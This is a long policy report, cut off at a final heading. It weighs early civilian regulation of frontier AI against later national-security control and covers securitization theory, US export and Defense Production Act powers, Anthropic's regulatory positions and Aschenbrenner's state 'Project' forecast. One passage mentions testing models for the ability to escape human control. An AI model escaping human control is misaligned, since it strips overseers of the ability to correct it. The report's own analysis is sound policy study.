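# Civilian regulation of AI now versus national-security control later

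## What is being compared, and the powers involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies build them, and most of the leading ones are American. Governments increasingly want a say in how these companies do it, but people who work on AI policy disagree about which part of government should have that say, and how early. Some advocates of safety rules argue that if a country does not build accountable civilian oversight soon, its national-security agencies will take control later, hastily and secretly. Some opponents answer that the security agencies will take over anyway and perhaps should. Others say that civilian regulation creates the tools those agencies will use, or that neither is needed.

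The two kinds of control look very different from inside a company. Under the European Union's AI Act, a civilian law adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic involved). The developer must then notify the European Commission, but it may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and it can challenge any fine from the Commission in the EU's Court of Justice. The threshold is published, so anyone can read it in advance and lobby to change it.

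An is-informed letter is a notice from the US Commerce Department telling one company that a named product needs an export licence from now on. Commerce issues no public rule first, so the company learns of the requirement when the letter arrives, and its competitors and customers may learn of it only if somebody publishes the letter. Commerce sent one to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the licence requirement covered every foreign person in the world.

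In this report, civilian oversight means rules for AI developers that are set by statute or public rulemaking, administered by a body outside the military and intelligence services, and open to examination by courts, legislators and the public. Security control means directing AI development through defence, intelligence or emergency powers, whether or not the state owns the companies. Real cases often mix the two. The Commerce Department, for example, is a civilian department that also exercises national-security powers.

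### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists use "securitization" (unrelated to the financial term) to mean moving an issue out of ordinary politics and into the realm of security. The standard account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who are known as the "Copenhagen School" because they worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. In their definition, someone presents an issue as a threat to survival (an "existential threat") that requires emergency measures and justifies "actions outside the normal bounds of political procedure" (quoted in Baele and Thomson, *Securitization Theory*).

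Somebody has to declare the threat. Buzan and his co-authors call this person or body the "securitizing actor". It need not be a government, and their list includes lobbyists and pressure groups as well as political leaders and bureaucracies. The actor claims that a "referent object", something people value highly such as the state or its citizens, may not survive. An audience then has to accept the claim, and with it measures that it would not tolerate in ordinary times. If the audience does not accept them, as sometimes happens, the actor has made only a "securitizing move".

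The theory is about what declaring a threat does, and it leaves open whether the threat is real. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the 1998 book's comparison with betting, promising and naming a ship, all cases where saying the words performs the act. That makes the words useful to people who want power, and Wæver warned in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that power holders can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it. He and his colleagues mostly thought securitization was bad because it leaves less room for political argument, but that judgement is separate from the theory. Someone who believes frontier AI could kill a great many people might accept their whole description of the process and still welcome the result.

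Military involvement alone doesn't meet the definition either. For example, an army that buys a chatbot to draft paperwork has not securitized AI. In an interview that Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada published, Buzan said that the military did not seem to him to be intrinsically about security issues.

Four observable signs follow from the theory and from later corrections to it.

1. Threat framing. Officials describe AI as a danger to the nation's survival, or as a contest with an enemy that the nation must not lose, where they might have talked about product safety or jobs. This comes straight from the definition. It is the easiest sign to find and the weakest. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese policy, describes similar rhetoric about AI threats in all of them and quite different institutional practice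 behind it.
2. Transfer of responsibility. A defence department, an intelligence agency or a national-security staff takes over work that a commerce or science ministry used to do. The original theory paid little attention to this. As Baele and Thomson recount, later scholars objected that securitization also happens through routine practices, such as linking databases or setting up specialist institutions, sometimes without any dramatic speech.
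3. Emergency or security powers. These are the "extraordinary measures" of the definition: the government acts under a law written for war, defence or espionage, where it might have asked the legislature for a new one. The sign can mislead, because governments use such laws for humdrum purposes too. President Biden used a Korean War defence statute to speed up the supply of baby formula in 2022, as AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) recalls.
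4. Secrecy. If securitization shrinks the room for political argument, one would expect officials to withhold the evidence, the order or the reasons for it. Civilian regulators also keep secrets, mostly commercial ones, so the thing to look for is whether a court or a legislative committee can get at the reasons.

Any one of these has an innocent explanation. Threat framing is especially hard to interpret in this debate, since many advocates of civilian regulation also say that AI could end human life. By the 1998 definition, they have made half of a securitizing move, because they name an existential threat but ask for an ordinary law. A transfer of responsibility together with secret orders would be much stronger evidence than any number of speeches.

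### Degrees of state control

The mildest power a government can use is to require companies to report information. Biden's 2023 executive order applied to companies training models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the European threshold. According to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, these companies had to give the government notice of their training plans, an outline of how they would handle the hazards, and the results of red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not require any specific test. President Trump repealed it at the start of his second term.

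Licensing goes further, because the developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. Procurement leverage needs no new law, because the government is a large customer and can choose to buy only from companies that meet its conditions. The government can also use export licences to control who abroad may have a product. In soft nationalization, the state combines many such powers (contracts, export rules, security requirements, equity stakes, vetoes) and makes more and more of the company's important choices, while the company remains legally private. In full nationalization, the state takes ownership of the company or its key assets.

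The most extreme option is a government AGI project, a state-led programme to build AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. People often compare it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government could establish such a project without buying anyone out, by claiming so much of the available computing power for its own use that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether this would work, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

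Civilian and military control can each range from mild to strict, as these illustrations show.

| Degree of control | Under civilian oversight | Under security control |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers file test results with a regulator, which answers to the legislature | Developers brief an intelligence agency on classified terms |
| Licensing | A regulator applies published criteria, and courts hear appeals | Officials decide on secret criteria |
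| Procurement | The terms are public, and losing bidders can protest | A defence ministry shuts out a supplier and withholds its reasons |
| Export licences | A published rule covers every company | A letter binds one company |
| Soft nationalization | A statute defines the state's stakes and vetoes | The state obtains them in private, under threat of something worse |
| Ownership | The legislature votes the money, and auditors report on it | The executive takes the assets under emergency powers |
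| State AGI project | A civilian agency runs it, with an outside board that can stop it | A defence or intelligence agency runs it in secret |

A drug regulator can forbid a company to sell its only product. This is about as strict as government gets with a business, but it isn't considered security control, because the criteria are public and the company can appeal. A defence contract may impose few requirements on a supplier. Even a government AGI project could have some independent review. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over new training runs. To compare measures, we therefore need to know who decides, under what law, and who can review the decision.

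The answers often conflict. Biden's reporting requirement looks civilian because the reports went to the Commerce Department, but its legal basis was the defence statute he also used for baby formula, and no legislature voted on the requirement. An is-informed letter also comes from Commerce, but it is issued on national-security grounds, and the statute behind it exempts export-control decisions from the usual American public-comment requirements and from most of the usual court review.

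### The main American powers

The relevant statute is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950. It has three working parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III funds expanded production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the remaining powers, including the authority to demand information from companies for what The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* calls industrial base assessments. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property and set prices and wages, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

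Title I matters most for control of AI, and the president can use it without declaring an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that there is no other way to meet the need without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Computing chips fit that description fairly well, but a trained model fits it less well because a company can make another copy at little cost. There is also little precedent for using the Act to change what a model will do. When the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to invoke the Act against Anthropic, Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told AP that no government had ever used it to compel a company to make a product the company considers unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

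Congress has to keep renewing the DPA, and most of its powers lapsed for some weeks in the autumn of 2025. The renewal that ended the lapse ran only to 30 January 2026, and in December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026. Trump invoked the Act's financial powers again on 22 October, for oil production (Reuters, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*), so his administration evidently treats at least those powers as in force. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would make Title I an emergency power in the plain sense, which it isn't now.

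The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for export licensing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps lists of goods, software and technology that need a licence for some or all destinations. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so the rules can apply to a company's own staff. The bureau can impose a licence requirement quickly by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. One regulation, for instance, lets it tell a company that specific transactions need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

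How far this power extends to AI is unsettled. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. The 2026 letter treated such access as an export anyway, the firm notes, while a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access was still before Congress. The firm also observes that the bureau could have acted more publicly by publishing a temporary control that applied to every developer, once it had identified the technical features that worried it.

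Supply-chain-risk designation is a purchasing power that lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive government systems. Congress wrote it for cases where an adversary might sabotage or subvert equipment in those systems. The department can limit what it discloses about its reasons, and when it does, the supplier cannot challenge the exclusion through the ordinary bid protest, either at the government's audit office or in court. The designation doesn't forbid the supplier to sell to anyone else, but it can still do a lot of damage, because other contractors may have to keep the supplier's product out of their own defence work.

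Under a 2009 executive order, authorized officials can classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if its disclosure could damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it. The order covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own research normally falls outside it unless the company takes on classified work or uses classified data. Under a separate 1951 law, the patent office can order a private applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency objects to publication.

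### The two testing institutes

Two government bodies that test frontier models are near the boundary between civilian oversight and security control. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is part of the US Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, is part of the government's science and technology department and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both examine models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

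Civilian departments created both institutes, but neither institute began with its own statute, and neither could demand a model or block its release. They got early access because the companies agreed to give it. Under the definition above, this makes them civilian bodies but not full civilian oversight, because developers had no public rule to break and no decision to appeal. Much of what the institutes test for also directly interests the security agencies.

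## The case for civilian regulation now as the lesser evil

Many people who worry about AI want a civilian regulator with more power than the two testing institutes, including the power to forbid the release of a frontier model. Critics wary of government object that such a regulator would have great power over a technology that may become a main source of economic and military strength, and that a bad government could use that power to reward its friends or stay in office.

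Proponents of the lesser-evil argument concede much of this, but they expect the state to exercise power over AI either way. If there is no civilian regulator when AI starts to alarm governments, they argue, defence and intelligence officials will control it instead. The argument has five steps.

1. As AI systems improve, their importance for national power and security will become obvious to governments.
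2. Governments will then act, whatever they thought about regulation beforehand.
3. What they do will depend largely on the laws, agencies and expertise that already exist.
4. A government without civilian institutions for AI will act hastily and secretly, and its measures will be hard to reverse.
5. So a country should build accountable civilian oversight early, even at some cost.

Steps 1 and 2 are the easiest to believe, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 is one example of a government acting. Step 3 is harder to believe. It rests on the idea that an official in an emergency can't set up an agency in a week, so she looks for a law that lets her act immediately. In the United States, the available laws are the Defense Production Act, export licensing and the Pentagon's purchasing powers, and the people who know how to use them are accustomed to working in secret.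 Political scientists disagree about how far existing institutions shape what governments do in a crisis.

Step 4 makes several claims, some of which could be true without the others. For instance, a legislature can pass a panicky law in public, and a defence ministry can spend years on a careful secret plan.

### Preventing security control, or making it accountable

People who call early regulation the lesser evil may mean that it prevents national-security control, or that such control will come regardless and early regulation makes it more accountable.

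Suppose a model helps criminals shut down a region's water supply, and the president's advisers meet that night. If early civilian regulation has worked as intended, the head of a civilian AI agency comes to the meeting with test results and the legal power to make the developer withdraw the model. The president lets her handle the response, and the Defense Department never takes charge.

If civilian regulation succeeds only in providing accountability, the president still puts the Defense Department in charge. But a statute already requires the government to report such orders to a congressional committee, and courts have the authority to review them. A few hundred civil servants outside the department understand the models well enough to notice when an official makes false claims about them. The department can therefore keep less of what it does secret, and it will find it harder to keep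 control after the emergency ends.

These two hopes call for different laws, and a country could write one kind well and the other not at all. To prevent a takeover, a regulator has to be good enough at handling dangerous models that a frightened president would leave the job to it. That probably means fast procedures, staff with security clearances and strong powers over companies. To make a takeover accountable, the legislature has to write rules that bind the government itself.

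### A comparison with invented numbers

Let p be the chance of a security takeover if the country does not regulate early, and H the harm that the takeover would do. Let q and h be the chance and the harm if it does regulate early. The last quantity, c, is the cost of the early regulation itself, including any abuse of the regulator's own powers. Early regulation is then better when

pH > qh + c

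In an example with invented numbers, p = 0.30, H = 100 and c = 5. Without early regulation, the expected harm is 0.30 × 100 = 30. With it, the total depends on how the regulation changes the chance and the harm of a takeover.

| Effect of early regulation | q | h | qh + c | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover becomes less likely | 0.20 | 100 | 25 | Better by 5 |
| A takeover becomes less harmful | 0.30 | 80 | 29 | Better by 1 |
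| A takeover becomes more likely | 0.35 | 100 | 40 | Worse by 10 |

The same inequality can be written as

(p − q)H + q(H − h) > c

The first term is the value of prevention and the second is the value of accountability. In the first row of the table, prevention is worth 0.10 × 100 = 10, twice the regulation's cost of 5. In the second row, accountability is worth 0.30 × 20 = 6, slightly more than the cost. In the third row, prevention is worth −5 because the regulation makes a takeover more likely, and the country still bears the cost of 5.

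Two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and how bad a secret military programme would be, and still disagree about early regulation, because they disagree about whether it would raise or lower the chance of a takeover (p − q) and the resulting harm (H − h), and by how much. With these numbers, a regulator that doesn't change the harm is worth having only if it brings the chance of a takeover below 0.25. One that doesn't change the chance has to bring the harm below about 83, and one whose existence raises the chance to 0.35 has to bring it below about 71.

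The argument also depends on the size of p, so forecasts of a government AGI project are directly relevant. If p were only 0.05, even a regulator that removed the danger completely would prevent 5 units of expected harm while causing 5. If p were 0.95 and nothing could change it, a regulator that cut the harm from 100 to 80 would still reduce expected harm by 0.95 × 20 = 19. Someone who believes a takeover is almost inevitable therefore has more reason to support accountability.

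The signs of H and c in the example are also open to dispute. Someone who thinks defence officials would manage AI better than private companies would make H negative, and would then want a takeover to be more likely. Many supporters of AI rules think the rules would prevent accidents and attacks, which could make c negative. They would want regulation whatever the security agencies did. The lesser-evil argument is therefore mainly useful for persuading people who think regulation is bad in itself.

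### Building the capacity first

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. It recommends that governments avoid heavy rules for now but spend very freely on becoming able to regulate. This position rests on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility of AI arriving within ten years that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that a technology with such important military uses will inevitably come under some government oversight. The fourth is that the institutions needed for good oversight take years to build, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will act too late.

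Winter and Bullock warn that an unprepared government may resort to "hamfisted and overly harsh regulation", or may regulate so incompetently that it hurts companies without helping anyone else. They also consider a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will stop private work on the most advanced AI and run its own "Manhattan Project". They compare the government in his scenario to a student who stays up all night before an exam, and say such a project would go better if the government already had good information, qualified staff and flexible rules. People who want to avoid such a project also have reason to support these preparations, because a government with other good options is less likely to start one.

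So they claim both benefits. They offer historical evidence that governments regulate new technologies badly, including a 1992 law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They offer much less evidence that a well-prepared government holds back. They write that a better-informed government will not have to be so heavy-handed in an emergency. That may be true, but a government can use more force than it has to. They expect a state project to go better because officials would be more competent, but more competent officials are not necessarily more accountable and can be very secretive.

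The measures they propose are mostly mild. They want developers to report test results to the government and employees who report dangers to have legal protection. They also suggest more government testing, much better pay for technical staff and a reserve corps of private experts who could advise the government in an emergency. By their account, the reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have asked roughly five companies to send one email every few months. They argue that a measure would be worth the money even if it had only a 5 per cent chance of doing some good.

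In effect, they put c close to zero. Their reasoning works well for money, which a government can afford to waste, but not for a measure that might make a takeover more likely or worse. Winter and Bullock confine their advice to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but critics of early regulation dispute that new state capacity meets that test.

They concede that a government with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and say elected politicians must therefore supervise the agencies. They also left any large expansion of emergency powers, such as the Defense Production Act, out of their proposals because of the danger of abuse. They think the government appeared to be abusing such powers in its dispute with Anthropic, though they add that in a real emergency one might want the executive to take the same steps. But one of the supervisors they rely on in the United States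 is the White House, where a takeover would very likely start.

### Acting before governments lose the ability

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants early action for nearly the opposite reason. He fears that governments will later be too weak to slow or stop AI development if they decide they must.

He imagines an international agreement under which states ban training runs above a certain size, move all large collections of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade. He lists fifteen developments that could make such an agreement difficult or impossible, several of them almost irreversible. One is progress in training methods, which reduces the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Estimates of this reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A training run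 that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years at the slowest rate, and only one at the fastest.

A dangerous model that already exists is harder still to deal with. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it. No government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett doubts that anyone will recognize the point of no return in advance, so he advises governments to act early and cautiously.

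This is a problem for step 2 of the lesser-evil argument, because governments might want to act but be unable to. It also gives a physical reason to believe part of step 4. A government that acts while only large data centres matter can leave everyone else alone. If it waits until a small cluster can run a catastrophically dangerous model, it has to watch the small clusters too. Late control would be more intrusive even if the officials were patient and well-meaning.

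However, Barnett isn't trying to keep the security agencies out, and his early measures would themselves give the state new powers. He suggests requiring chips to report their location in order to work, limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, making reports on what new models can do compulsory, and perhaps stationing government inspectors permanently at AI companies. He considers the drawbacks small compared with what is at stake. He also observes that a state needs largely the same tools to steer AI development as to halt it. People who fear a takeover will notice that these tools would also make it easier for the state to take control.

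### Anthropic's case, from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. To show how fast AI was improving, the company cited a test of real software problems on which the best score had risen from 1.96 per cent to 49 per cent in a year. It warned that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would hold back progress and fail to prevent disasters.

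It asked for laws that would make AI companies publish their safety policies and test results, give them reasons to make the policies effective, and impose no unnecessary burdens. The proposal was modeled on Anthropic's own safety policy, which requires the company to add safeguards as its systems reach defined levels of ability. Such a law would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival with no policy, so the company had an interest in it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

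In its essay, Anthropic predicted that governments would act, and that they would act badly if they acted late. This is only part of the lesser-evil argument, because the bad outcome Anthropic described was a clumsy law, and it did not predict that defence or intelligence agencies would take over.

Two months earlier, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom of California about a state AI bill. It said that catastrophic AI risks were in theory a national-security matter and might be best handled by the federal government, but it feared that Congress would not act in time, in which case the alternative to a state law was no law. It also urged California not to "commandeer" the bill's provisions for unrelated goals, out of concern that civilian officials might misuse a civilian law.

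The eighteen months ended in about April 2026. By then California and New York had passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. Anthropic had supported the California law in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025), arguing that AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington". Congress had passed nothing comparable, and Winter and Bullock wrote in April that frontier AI development in the United States was almost entirely unregulated. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter under export law.

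This is roughly the order of events one would expect from steps 3 and 4. The government had no civilian statute made for the purpose, so it used an existing security power and applied it to a single company. But this is one case, and nobody can know whether Commerce would have held back if Congress had created an AI regulator in 2025.

Also in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much more than transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that many safety advocates had so far pushed for measures that "preserve optionality" because nothing stronger seemed possible. He now wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to escape human control, and to automate AI research in ways that make the other dangers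 worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

He doesn't claim such an agency would keep the security services out. He thinks AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures. His regulator could turn out to be a step toward much tighter control.

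Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei worries about state power. He suggests that judges or a legal review panel might have an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that the law should stop the government from buying Americans' personal data for mass analysis. These proposals would probably do more than the aviation-style agency to reduce the harm of a security takeover, because they restrict what the government itself may do.

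### The warnings after California's veto

SB 1047, the bill that Anthropic had written to Newsom about, would have required any company that spent more than $100 million training a model to write, publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes. The California Assembly passed it 49 to 15 and the Senate passed it 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Some supporters of SB 1047 had warned that opponents would regret defeating it. Before the veto, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that it was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". Afterwards, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he pointed out that the governor had promised to regulate AI in some other way, probably by restricting particular uses of it. Mowshowitz expected an ever-growing list of vague duties for everyone who uses AI, much like the European Union's AI Act. In the LessWrong copy of the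 post, he called for a new effort "before something far worse fills the void".

Other supporters sounded angrier. Scott Alexander (2024) wrote in *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* that some of their statements were perhaps slightly threatening. They said that regulation was inevitable, that moderates friendly to Silicon Valley had written this bill, and that "anti-tech socialists" would write the next one. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, called this "a kind of revenge arc" and hoped that safety advocates would instead break the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

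These warnings have the same form as the lesser-evil argument, that rejecting a rule now will lead to a worse one later. But the writers expected the worse rule to be a broader civilian law, not control by the security agencies. And when safety advocates who will help write the next bill warn that it will be worse, the warning can be a threat rather than just a prediction, because they can make it come true. They have no such influence over the Defense Department, so a warning about a military takeover has to rest on evidence about how governments behave.

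California's next major law on frontier AI, SB 53, did not bear out the warnings that later rules would be worse. It passed in 2025 and was narrower than SB 1047, consisting mainly of transparency rules with some protection for whistleblowers, which is close to what Ball had suggested. Some supporters of SB 1047 had feared instead that no further attempt would follow. One commenter in the forum discussion *SB 1047 gets vetoed* wrote that "there might not be another try" and that no other state would now copy the bill. New York and Illinois have since passed transparency laws of their own. For frontier safety rules, the gloomy forecasts on both sides were wrong within two years. This is a reason to be careful with claims that later rules will be worse, though California wrote SB 53 in fairly calm conditions, and the lesser-evil argument is about what governments do when they are frightened.

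### Whether early rules would displace security control

Even if steps 1 to 4 are true, step 5 doesn't follow. The first four steps cover only what happens in a country without civilian institutions, so they don't establish what would happen in a country that has them. A patient who refuses physiotherapy may end up needing an operation, but she might have needed it even with physiotherapy. Likewise, even if "something will be done", early rules might not replace what the security agencies would have done.

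Civilian regulation can prevent a national-security takeover only if it removes the government's reason for taking control. If officials fear accidents or terrorism, an agency that can block dangerous models might well satisfy them. If they want the best cyberweapons before China gets them, safety tests won't change that, and a good test report might even show the defence ministry how valuable a model is. So the argument that regulation would prevent a takeover is much stronger if the takeover would begin with a disaster than if it would begin with an arms race.

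Some people want both regulation and a state project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that would support one another. One is domestic regulation, under which companies would at first notify the government of large training runs and might later need its permission. Another is a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies, which would eventually carry out the frontier training runs itself. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or to one country. In his plan, early regulation is also a first step towards a state-led project. He also expects that companies may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to protect their models from foreign spies, which would bring those agencies into the industry quite early.

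*Soft Nationalization*, an analysis of how the US government is likely to behave, predicts that the boundary between regulation and nationalization "will become hazy". It predicts that the government will satisfy its security concerns by combining many smaller powers over AI companies, which is soft nationalization, and will turn to full nationalization only as a last resort. If so, early regulation might make state ownership less likely, because the government could get what it wanted through lesser measures. It might also make soft nationalization more likely, by adding to the powers that the government can combine. A single estimate of "the chance of a takeover" would therefore combine two probabilities that early regulation might move in opposite directions.

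The case for accountability avoids most of these difficulties because it can hold even if the security agencies take control anyway. It depends on what the early law says, especially whether it still applies after they do. California's SB 53 makes companies publish their safety policies and protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. It may help the public understand what the companies are building, but it gives nobody a right to see a secret Defense Department order or challenge one in court. A country could pass many such laws without changing h much.

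## The case that the state will take control anyway, and perhaps should

Some people think a national-security takeover of AI is almost certain, whatever laws a country passes beforehand. Others want the state to take control of AI soon. People often hold both beliefs, but they can hold either without the other. Somebody who dreads a secret military AI programme may still expect one, and a socialist may want public ownership of AI without expecting Congress ever to vote for it.

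Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who predicted an AI "Manhattan Project", believes both that the state will take control of AI and that it should. He insists that he is mainly making a prediction, but most of his reasons explain why the United States needs such a project.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take control of AI development. He thinks superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, would bring new kinds of weapons and explosive economic growth, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. He calls it "an insane proposition" that the government would leave developing superintelligence to a San Francisco start-up.

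He expects officials to change their minds about AI as abruptly as they did about Covid-19. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. For AI, he expects roughly this course:

1. By 2025 or 2026, AI brings in more than $100 billion a year for big technology companies and beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving.
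2. Around 2026 or 2027, officials become frightened. A model may have helped a novice make a bioweapon or broken into critical systems by itself, or somebody may have discovered Chinese spies in the leading labs.
3. By 2027 or 2028, and perhaps as early as late 2026, the government has some kind of AGI project under way.
4. By 2028 or 2029, AI systems are automating AI research and making a decade's progress in a year. Superintelligence exists by 2030.

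The project need not involve buying the companies. Aschenbrenner thinks the labs' relationship with the Defense Department might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the labs and the large cloud-computing companies. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would vote trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

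OpenAI and Anthropic were still separate private companies in November 2026, near the start of his range. That doesn't refute his prediction, since the range runs to 2028. But his date for the project depends on his date for AGI, and Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that the claim of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

A bigger problem is that Aschenbrenner lists things only a government could do and concludes that the government will do them. Governments often fail to do what they need to do, as his own history of the atomic bomb shows. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In 1941 an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. The government eventually built the bomb, but one success after two years of delays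 is weak evidence that a government takeover of AI is "inevitable". The Covid comparison is also weak, because although Washington spent enormous sums very quickly, it bought vaccines from drug companies rather than taking the companies over.

Even if he is right, he says the timing, the allies who join and the competence of the project remain open. He argues that an early start would be better than a chaotic late one, and complains that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks and balances would be. This is very close to the accountability version of the lesser-evil argument.

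He nevertheless thinks most current work on AI governance is a sideshow. He writes that regulation might be appropriate if AI developed slowly, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week. Officials might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months over ambiguous safety measurements, just as spies report that China has stolen the model. No agency could settle that through public rulemaking, but a law passed years earlier could specify who decides, who must be told and who can overrule the decision.

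### Whether powerful technologies always end up under the state

Aschenbrenner relies mainly on one precedent. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, proposes as a general rule that every technology that has both civilian and military uses and seriously alters the power of states has come under government authority "in national security applications". His examples are nuclear technology, space launch, telecommunications, the internet and cryptography.

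The last four words make the rule much weaker than it sounds. The US government completely controls its classified networks, but it has nothing like that control over the commercial internet, which is physically separate. By this rule, the state could keep its own secret AI programme while private companies went on selling models to everybody else, which is what Grogan expects.

Cryptography fits the rule badly. The government treated encryption software as a munition and demanded that officials have access to the keys, but it lost the fight once free software had spread too widely to control. Grogan admits this but still counts the case in his favour, arguing that the government had first established the principle of access. If a defeat like that counts as support for the rule, the rule doesn't predict much. He also says his analysis of Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work would stand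 whichever way the courts ruled.

Other technologies don't fit this pattern. Some of Aschenbrenner's critics replied in 2024 that every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet no government ever started a Manhattan Project for it. Private inventors and companies developed electricity, and most of its production is still private. Steel, explosives and computing have much the same history. Armed forces buy all of these, often as minor customers, because the secrets lie in the last few steps of making a weapon. A foreign engineer who understands jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the government oversees so much of their supply chain.

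Whether AI will be another exception depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into something of military use. In 2024 it seemed to take quite a lot. GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of the problems in a test of real software work, but a product called Devin, which added tools and a working procedure to a model, solved between 14 and 23 per cent. If additions matter that much, a defence ministry can keep its own secret and let the company sell the model freely. A model that could plan and carry out a cyberattack without additions would be much more like a finished weapon.

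The Pentagon has already used a commercial AI model for military targeting without owning the company that made it. Grogan reports that Maven, a targeting system with Anthropic's Claude built into it, suggested and ranked targets at the start of the US campaign in Iran, when American forces struck about a thousand targets in 24 hours. But at about that time the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it evidently wasn't satisfied with being an ordinary customer.

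According to Grogan, the Pentagon accepted essentially the same restrictions from OpenAI a day after it rejected them from Anthropic. He infers that officials objected to Anthropic's power to withdraw its service, regardless of its current terms. A grudge against Anthropic would explain the difference about as well, and Grogan mentions a leaked Anthropic memo that criticized the administration.

The comparison with electricity is also imperfect because a trained AI model, unlike a power station, can be stolen by copying a file. The file contains the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and a spy who copies them gets the benefit of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This gives governments a reason to guard AI companies more closely than steelworks, but it doesn't follow that they have to own them.

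The two men also disagree about what the state would want. Aschenbrenner wants the government to keep the weights locked away. Grogan thinks officials will prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a government with its own copy can retrain it on secret data and no supplier can take it back. If Grogan is right, the state could have nearly everything it wants without merging the labs or running its own project.

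### The security case for wanting state control

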